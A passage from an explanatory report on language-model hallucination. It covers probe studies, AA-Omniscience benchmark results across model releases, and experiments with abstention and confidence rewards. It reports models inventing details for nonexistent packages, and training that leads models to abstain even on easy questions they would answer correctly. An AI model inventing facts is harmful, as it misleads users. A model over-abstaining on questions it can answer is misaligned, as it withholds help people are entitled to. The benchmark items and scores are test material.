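Other studies found better results on unfamiliar data. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports an AUROC of at least 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on Llama's answers to science questions and tested it on trivia, where it scored 0.90 for errors that varied and 0.74 for errors that repeated. Both sets consist of short factual questions, so they differ fairly little. Nguyen and colleagues' network beat the models' own decisions by about 7 percentage points on two new sets of unanswerable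 questions.

A failed probe is weak evidence that the model has no signal, because the probe may have learned the wrong thing. If a probe trained on trivia has learned to recognise obscure names, it won't work on document summaries, even if the model does have a signal there. But anyone building a general hallucination detector still has to solve this failure to generalise.

### Signals that only a researcher can read

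Some probes may not measure self-knowledge. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model could detect invented names and other details in text written by other models. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects unsupported statements by passing the text through a separate "observer" model, without access to the model that wrote it. In these cases the probe detects something another well-informed reader could notice, such as a claim that doesn't fit the source.

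A second model can detect errors that the first one misses. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This is why adding a second model improved Tan and colleagues' probes. A second model helps people catch errors, but the improvement is not evidence that the first model could have caught its own errors alone.

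A model can also contain information that its wording doesn't reflect. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a model trained on Classical Chinese. The model's expressions of doubt could in theory have tracked its internal measures of uncertainty, but they did not. It had learned those expressions from its training text as a matter of style. This fits the structural view's account of pretraining, and it leaves post-training to connect expressions of doubt to internal uncertainty.

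The experiments that change a model's activations are therefore better evidence of usable self-knowledge than any probe. In Haiku and Gemma, changing the signal changed whether the model answered, so these chat models do use it. The Karpathy example shows, however, that the signal can respond to the wrong thing.

### From small models to the largest

Outsiders can study activations only in models whose developers release the weights, so most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, but it dates from October 2024 and was Anthropic's lightweight model. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these.

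Comparisons between model sizes suggest that the signal is clearer in larger models. In all five families that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the larger model's margin better separated answerable from unanswerable questions. Gemma's AUROC, for example, rose from 0.75 at 4 billion parameters to 0.88 at 12 billion. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* also reports better probes from larger models.

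The errors that remain in larger models may be harder to detect. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, but errors that stayed the same across samples remained about as common or increased slightly. For example, if a small model makes 30 varying errors and 5 consistent ones in 100 answers, and a large model makes 10 and 5, consistent errors rise from 14% of all errors to 33%. A detector that relies on disagreement between samples will then miss a larger share of the errors.

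Most of these studies also made models answer immediately, while many newer models reason at length first. A model that reasons can propose several answers, detect that they disagree and abstain, a rough version of semantic entropy. This should help with questions like strangers' birthdays, where guesses tend to vary. It is less likely to help when the model produces the same false association each time, unless its reasoning also brings up a fact that contradicts it.

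## Whether hallucination falls as models become more capable

A model can give fewer wrong answers because it knows more or because it abstains more. These two causes are easy to separate, because

wrong answers per 100 questions = (100 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

with accuracy as a percentage and the hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it, as a share of the questions not answered correctly. More knowledge reduces the first factor, and more abstention reduces the second. If hallucination comes from limited intelligence, both factors should fall as models improve. On the incentive view, the second depends on what developers reward, so it could stay high in a very capable model.

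### What AA-Omniscience asks

The original AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues had a GPT-5 agent write the questions from authoritative sources, then revise or remove the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several right answers, so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020. The team also tested models from many companies on the questions to make sure the questions were hard enough.

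Models answer without web search. The prompt tells them to say when they don't know the answer, because that is better than a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know but suggests two possible answers, the grader should mark the question as not attempted, so the test doesn't count openly hedged guesses as hallucinations.

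A model may guess more often in ordinary use, where users don't give it this instruction. But the test questions are much harder than most questions users ask, so a hallucination rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a chatbot's everyday answers are false.

### The first results

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025 gave more right answers than wrong ones. Four of the 36 show how differently models of that time behaved. The last column follows from the other two:

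| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but had a higher net score because it guessed much less.

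Among models with published weights, larger ones were clearly more accurate. Wang and colleagues' work on limited memory would predict this, since a model with more parameters can store more facts. But larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than other models of its size and some larger ones.

General capability also predicted the hallucination rate poorly. Jackson and colleagues compared the results with the Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests of mathematics, science, coding and other skills. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but had poor net scores because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B did worse than leading models on most general tests, but its hallucination rate of 51% was among the lowest in the study. This gave it a higher net score than Kimi K2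 Thinking, a larger and generally more capable model.

This conclusion rests on plots and examples, and the 36 models are not independent, because models from one company share training methods. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates were all Anthropic's, and they ranged from the small Haiku to the large Opus. Shared training methods seem a likelier explanation for their low rates than size or intelligence.

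### How the most accurate model can have a high rate

Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1 in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy to show differences between models. Most models therefore score lower on the new version, which has 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest reasoning setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The gap between these figures is the share of wrong answers, about 12 per 100 questions. The other 9 questions brought abstentions or partly correct answers. Fable's hallucination rate was therefore

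12 / (100 − 79) = 12/21 ≈ 57%

Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

The same 12 wrong answers can sound rare or common:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12/100 | 12% |
| Questions answered right or wrong | 12/91 | 13% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 12/21 | 57% |

The first figure is how often someone who asks such questions will get a false answer. The last is how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one.

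Learning more can raise a model's hallucination rate even if it makes no new errors. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 48. Its hallucination rate is 20%, because it gave wrong answers to 12 of the 60 questions it didn't get right. It then learns the answers to 39 of the questions it had abstained on, which raises its accuracy to 79%, the same as Fable's. It still gets the same 12 wrong, but they are now 12 of 21, so its hallucination rate is 57%. This could happen to real models, because Tan and colleagues found that as models get larger, the errors they repeat every time stay about equally common.

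Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as accuracy rises. If 5% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that knew everything and always answered would score 95% on accuracy and 100% on hallucination rate.

Very different models had the lowest hallucination rates in December. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at particular reasoning settings, both had rates of 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a small model with about 1.7 billion parameters, had a rate of 8%.

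A model with a rate of 4% can give at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, so Fable gives at least three times as many as either Gemini model. But Fable also gives more right answers. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, so neither Gemini model's net score can be above 64. If a model's accuracy is *a*% and its hallucination rate is 4%, its net score is

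*a* − 0.04 × (100 − *a*) = 1.04*a* − 4

which is at most 64 only if *a* is at most about 65. Each Gemini model therefore answered at least 13 or so fewer questions correctly than Fable. It may not have known those answers, or it may have known some of them and abstained because it wasn't confident enough. The scores don't distinguish these cases.

Which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A hypothetical model with an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 4% would give 1.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, so its net score would be 58, which is 9 points lower than Fable's. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Fable would score 79 − 36 = 43 and the hypothetical model would score 60 − 4.8 = 55.

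The result for LFM3-1.7B fits OpenAI's argument that a model doesn't need to be large to avoid hallucinating. But a small model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. On the original questions, Jackson and colleagues at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, another very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A low rate shows good self-knowledge only if the model also answers the questions it can.

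Models show little sign of having memorised the part of the test that Artificial Analysis has published. Across the 86 models it had tested when version 1.1 came out, net scores were on average only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

### Knowledge and caution from one release to the next

Comparing successive models from one company helps to show which of the two factors changed. All but the last row of this table use the original questions:

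| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 57% | 12 |

Google's models improved first by answering more questions correctly and then by guessing less often. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had a hallucination rate of 88%. But Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. If both models had given wrong answers to 88% of the questions they failed to answer correctly on that test, their wrong answers would have fallen from about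 40 to about 25 per 100 questions without any change in their tendency to guess.

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate of 50%, down from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the drop to the model guessing less when it doesn't know the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, and Artificial Analysis later listed it at 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56% for Gemini 3 Pro.

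This is strong evidence that the model had usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong. Leaving aside partly correct replies, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 95 of every 100 questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 78. If the newer model had dropped 17 answers at random, it would have lost about 10 right ones, but it lost about one. This comparison resembles the test suggested earlier for the invented Model A. However, Google may have changed more than the model's caution, and right answers based on newly learned facts could have offset some that the model stopped giving.

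A company can also release a more knowledgeable model without this improvement, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. The model had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had measured, 57%. Its net score was only 20, as *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33. GPT-5.5's accuracy and net score imply that it gave wrong answers to about 86% of the questions it didn't get right. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had a lower hallucination rate of at most about 64%, based on its net score of 44 and an accuracy of no more than about 65%.

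By contrast, the hallucination rate of Anthropic's models rose for part of 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 gained 7 points of net score over Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. (Artificial Analysis listed an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37 for Opus 5, which imply a higher rate of about 62%.) The net score and the hallucination rate can rise together only if the model answers more questions correctly.

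Fable 5 took the lead in June mainly because of its accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 may have contributed to that result, since Anthropic's safety system passes certain questions to it. Fable 5.1 followed in September, with accuracy rising from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Per 100 questions, it gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones than Fable 5, so the net score stayed the same.

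Fable 5.2 then roughly halved the number of wrong answers, from 24 to 12 per 100, on a harder set of questions. Most of the reduction came from knowing more of the answers. If Fable 5.2 had kept its predecessor's hallucination rate of 73%, its higher accuracy would still have cut wrong answers to about 15 per 100. The further drop to 12 came from guessing less often. This split is approximate because the two models answered different sets of questions.

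Between November 2025 and December 2026, the highest accuracy on the test rose from 39% to 79%. Wrong answers from the most accurate model at the time fell from at least 39 per 100 questions to 12. By this measure, hallucination has fallen a great deal as models have become more capable. But the most accurate model's hallucination rate rose from at least 64% to 88% before falling to 57%, with another rise along the way. A more capable model answers more questions correctly, but its capability does not determine whether it answers the rest wrongly or declines to answer them.

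### Impossible algorithms and invented packages

More capable models might also be better at noticing that a request makes no sense. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested this with 270 impossible programming requests. Some asked for a provably impossible algorithm, such as one that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly using a fixed amount of memory. Others named software that doesn't exist, such as the package "dotenv-vault-lite". A good response would point out the problem.

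Dasu and colleagues gave the requests to 17 models with published weights, from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Their hallucination rate is the share of impossible requests to which a model responded with invented or baseless content:

| Parameters | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent software | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or fewer | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
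| 14–32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

(The last column is part of the one before it.) Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, but only somewhat better at recognising invented software. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, made up details for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. For "dotenv-vault-lite", it supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip.

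The best comparison is between two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which had similar training and differ mainly in size. Both had an overall rate of 46%. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities, at 26% against 30%, but no better on nonexistent software, at 80% against 79%.

The difference between the two kinds of request fits the structural view. Impossibility results are general principles that a model can learn from textbooks and apply to new cases, whereas it is an arbitrary fact whether anyone has published a package with a certain name. The models did much better when the name contained a clue. They went along with a misspelled version of a real package 14% of the time, but with an invented JavaScript package 94% of the time.

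Still, a model doesn't need to know every package to notice that it doesn't recognise one, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the name Michael Batkin. The requests may have discouraged this by assuming the package existed. Their wording also mattered, as models hallucinated on 64% of requests presented as examples for internal documentation and 43% of those from someone learning a programming language. Some of the failures may therefore come from a habit of doing what the user asks.

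Dasu and colleagues also count a response as a hallucination if the model warns that the package may not exist and then writes the code anyway. These responses made up 19% of the hallucinations, and this report's definition would exclude many of them. In the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, 29% of hallucinations came with a warning, compared with 4% in the two oldest models.

The larger models do better on theoretical impossibilities, but not because they refuse more of everything. The researchers added 91 similar requests that a programmer could fulfil, and all the models together wrongly refused only once in 1,547 attempts. However, the groups differ in more than size. The small models are mostly older, and the researchers ran every model of up to 32 billion parameters at reduced numerical precision. The study did not include the strongest commercial models.

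### Whether reasoning makes models guess more

In 2025 there was a good case that training models to reason made them hallucinate more. That April, OpenAI published results for its reasoning models on PersonQA, an internal test of facts about public figures. Its older model o1 had an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 16%. The newer o3 was more accurate (59%) but hallucinated more (33%), and the smaller o4-mini was the least accurate (36%) and hallucinated the most (48%). OpenAI said o3 scored higher than o1 on both measures because it makes more claims overall, both right and wrong.

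OpenAI's hallucination rates on PersonQA appear to be shares of all questions. If so, o1 answered about 63% of the questions and o3 about 92%. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. By the AA-Omniscience definition, the hallucination rate would have risen from about 30% for o1 to about 80% for o3, although o3 answered more questions correctly.

Also in 2025, Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Chaudhuri and Bell studied a broader problem with AbstentionBench, which combines 20 sets of questions that a model should not simply answer. For example, the answer may be unknown, or the question may rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, where such training concentrates.

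Right-or-wrong rewards could explain this result, especially since reasoning models usually learn from problems that have an answer. But the results on code are mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size that doesn't reason first. Yet MiniMax-M3, also a reasoning model, had the lowest rate of all 17 models, at 23%. It was the only one that did much better than the others on nonexistent software, which Dasu and colleagues attribute to its long deliberation.

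MiniMax-M3 deliberated so long on 28 of 361 requests that it used up its whole text allowance before giving an answer. When the researchers allowed it eight times as much text, it finished 23 of the 28.

Newer models also suggest that reasoning need not increase guessing. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini reasons before it answers and still abstained on about half of SimpleQA. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.2 at several reasoning settings, and its results at the top three allow a direct comparison:

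| Setting | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13 |
| Xhigh | 78% | 65 | 13 |
| Max | 79% | 67 | 12 |

More reasoning brought slightly more right answers and no more wrong ones. All three settings involve a lot of reasoning, so these results do not show what would happen without reasoning.

### What web search changes

AA-Omniscience tests only memory, but many chatbots can search the web, which should help most with arbitrary facts. Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3 Pro are consistent with this. The model's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on a test of memory and 55% lower on a test that involves searching.

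A model that can search still needs knowledge of its own. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that doesn't know the letters stand for "Model Context Protocol" may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get useless results. A model also has to recognise when it needs to search. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know relatively little but seldom guess, may suit systems that pass hard questions to a search tool.

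Programmers can automate some of this checking. In about 47% of the hallucinations in the study by Dasu and colleagues, the code installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist. A program could catch many of these by looking up each name in the official list of packages. But a lookup wouldn't catch another 43%, in which the code could run but came with a false claim about what it did.

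Capable models also hallucinate in longer conversations. HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, tests models on a series of questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and requires them to cite sources. A judging system then retrieves the sources and checks whether they support what the model wrote. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. That figure measures unsupported claims, so it isn't comparable with the rates on AA-Omniscience. Web search helps a model find real sources, but the model can still misreport their contents.

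## Whether changed training makes models admit uncertainty

Researchers can test the incentive view by training two copies of a model on the same questions and changing only how the training scores "I don't know". If rewards cause confident errors, the copy that is not penalized for abstaining should make fewer of them, even though it has no more knowledge than the other. Since 2025, several groups have run versions of this experiment on small open models.

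### Abstention lost through ordinary training

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards can almost eliminate abstention. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on competition mathematics, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as a problem with a key figure deleted. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on at most 1% of these questions and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 2–9%, depending on the test. All four models had abstained more often before the training.

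The researchers repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. After this training, Llama abstained on 70–79% of the unanswerable test questions and Qwen on 85–99%. The effect carried over from mathematics to other questions, such as where all aliens are located. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, hardly improved, abstaining on at most 4% of the unanswerable mathematics problems. However, Qwen's accuracy on a set of school-level problems fell from 90% to 85%.

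A question about a stranger's birthday is different, because it has an answer that the model doesn't know. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary factual questions. With right-or-wrong rewards, its accuracy rose from 39% to 56% and its abstentions fell from 6% to zero. The model still never abstained after a second stage of training that rewarded abstention, because it no longer produced any "I don't know" answers for the reward to reinforce.

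### Fine-tuning on new facts

An older concern is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers that people supply. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models are slow to learn facts that are new to them through fine-tuning, and that they hallucinate more as they learn them. One explanation is that the training teaches a model to state things it does not know.

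Later results support the same conclusion. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reference answers and tested it on four sets of factual questions. Its average accuracy fell from 32% to 25%, and its wrong answers rose from 53% to 75% of all questions. When the prompt included documents from a search, accuracy rose from 38% to 41%, and wrong answers rose from 54% to 59%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did more harm without documents because it taught the model to give answers beyond its knowledge. But the reference answers never included "I don't know", so the training also taught the model to answer every time, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

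One way to train models to admit uncertainty is to change the reference answers. Researchers using a method called R-Tuning sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, made "I don't know" the reference answer. Without documents, Llama's wrong answers fell to 34%, but its accuracy also fell, to 20%. The version trained with documents abstained on 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which were outside its subject, although the original model had solved 83% of them.

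### Three-way rewards

Wei and colleagues trained models using reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This got better results than a version that gave −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

The training method, GRPO, has the model write several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. Under the right-or-wrong reward, both score −1, so training favors neither. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores 0, above the average of −0.5, so it becomes more likely. If the group also contains several right answers, the average can rise above 0, and the abstention then becomes less likely.

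The table shows Llama's average results on the four sets of questions, as percentages of all questions:

| Documents in the prompt | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | −20.9 |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | −26.7 |
| No | Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 10.5 |
| Yes | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | −16.4 |
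| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Yes | Three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 |

Without documents, the three-way model gave about 43 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the right-or-wrong model, and about 6 fewer right ones. Abstaining at random on the same number of questions would have lost it about 18 right answers. Qwen2.5 7B was less selective, losing 10 right answers where random abstention would have lost about 20.

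The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining while leaving everything else alone. These are Llama's results on CRAG, the set of questions it trained on, with documents in the prompt:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

This is close to the experiment needed to test the incentive view, and the results move in the predicted direction at each step. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers per 100 questions for each right answer lost. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed more right answers than wrong ones, so a larger reward is not always better.

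### Models that learn to abstain too much

Gao and colleagues repeated the three-way method with different training questions and found a higher price. They trained Llama on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and also tested it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that played no part in the training. Their own method, KARL, is in the last row for each test:

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
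|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Natural Questions | Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Natural Questions | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| BioASQ | None | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| BioASQ | Right-or-wrong reward | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| BioASQ | Three-way reward | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
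| BioASQ | KARL | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

On BioASQ, the three-way reward removed most of the wrong answers but also reduced the original model's right answers by 17 per 100 questions. In some runs with small batches of training questions, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. Gao and colleagues trace the constant abstaining to early training, when many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. Abstaining always earns an above-average reward in such a group, so the model learns to abstain before it has practised answering.

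KARL bases the reward for abstaining on whether the model can answer the question. Abstaining scores −1 if at least one response in the group is right and 1 if none is. In a first stage of training, half of the questions use right-or-wrong rewards instead, so that the model practises answering. The resulting model gave more right answers than the original on both tests, but fewer than the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards alone. On Natural Questions, it gave 14 fewer per 100 than that model.

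A model can stop answering questions that it would almost certainly get right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* by training Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's typical probability of answering one of the 500 easy questions they tracked fell from almost 100% to under 1%. Yet when the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the rewards and penalties for only the hard questions in a control run, the model kept answering the easy ones. The penalties on hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering easy ones too.

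Recovery is slow because a model that hardly ever answers produces few right answers for training to reward. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Che and colleagues proved that the penalty's effect weakens in step with the reward's. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, started answering again only after more than 6,000 training steps.

They attribute *TruthRL*'s success to its small penalty of 1 and to training data on which answering every question probably did not lose points. The figures are consistent with this. When given documents, the untrained Llama got 49% of the CRAG questions right and 44% wrong, but it got more wrong than right on Natural Questions, where Gao and colleagues found the collapse.

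Other researchers have also tried to tie the reward for abstaining to the model's ability. *CalibraRL* (2026) found that a model sometimes abstained on questions it usually got right when it answered. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search the web, sets the reward for abstaining on each question at one minus a cautious estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly. The model therefore gets little reward for abstaining on a question it usually gets right.

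### Rewards for accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question during training but also state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer.

| | States 90% | States 30% |
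|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 |
| Wrong answer | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 |

Suppose the answer has a 30% chance of being right. A model that states 90% can expect 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27, and one that states 30% can expect 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. In general, if the chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

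The second term disappears when the model states its true chance of being right, so accurate confidence always gives the best expected score. The remaining term, *p*², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone would not always favor that answer, because a wrong answer given with 0% confidence would also earn a perfect score.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a reader to combine facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model could not always find the answer. They also tested it on six other sets of questions, from trivia to mathematics:

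| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. The model also tended to state higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, which it could not have done by simply stating its average accuracy every time. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.69, against 0.50 for the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Asking the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

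This training teaches models to put a low confidence number next to a doubtful answer, not to abstain, so a developer or user must decide what to do with it. Still, an answer such as "15 June, 1% confident" is not a hallucination as defined here, because the reader can see that it is doubtful.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward, and Che and colleagues use a version of it to avoid the collapse into abstention. They give correctness more weight because an expected reward of *p*², where *p* is the chance of success, gives a model little reason to improve an answer that is almost certainly wrong. Raising *p* from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward. If correctness counts double, the expected reward is *p* + *p*², and the same improvement adds 0.11.

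### Teaching a model to follow a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence target in each question, so that one model could answer more readily or abstain more often as required. In the first attempt to train this, described in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 4 billion parameters a random target with each question and set the penalty for errors to match. The attempt failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the target was.

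He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found an explanation in the arithmetic of GRPO. The method subtracts the group's average from each reward and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. This can erase the difference between a small penalty and a large one. Suppose half the responses in a group are abstentions, which earn 0, and half are wrong answers. A wrong answer earns −1 at a confidence target of 50% and −9 at a target of 90%, but in both cases the final rewards are 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

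He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets, at first only slightly, so that the largest penalties would not dominate the training. Their model, Qwen3 4B, then responded to the target. Across eight tests, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased its abstentions from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of the answers it did give from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The earlier failure came from a detail of the training method, not from a small model's inability to follow different thresholds.

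### Changing only the prompt

If a model can already estimate how likely its answers are to be correct, instructions might get it to use those estimates without further training. *I-CALM* tests this by telling the model the points for each outcome, asking for its confidence, and adding principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess to check whether abstaining had avoided a wrong answer.

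The test used PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things. For GPT-5 mini, the published rates imply these results per 100 questions:

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained, best guess right | Abstained, best guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 0 | 3 |
| "I don't know" allowed when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 26 | 45 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 9 | 35 |

The simple instruction removed most wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones. I-CALM kept about four-fifths of the right answers and removed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. The difference between the two was greater for Llama 3 8B, which answered 0.2% of the questions under the simple instruction and 45% under I-CALM.

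However, the models did not calculate expected scores from the stated points. I-CALM's usual points make answering worthwhile only above 70% confidence. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 lifts that threshold to 99.4%. In a version without the added principles, this change hardly affected GPT-5 mini, which withheld 48% of its wrong answers with the small penalty and 47% with the large one. When abstaining earned 40 points, more than any answer could, the model still gave 68% of the right answers it had. The prompt seems to make the model generally more cautious without setting a precise threshold.

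Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, argues that such instructions are unreliable when the model also misjudges its own answer. She proposes an external check that blocks an answer if repeated tries give different answers, if rewording the question changes the answer, or if the answer has little support in the supplied text.

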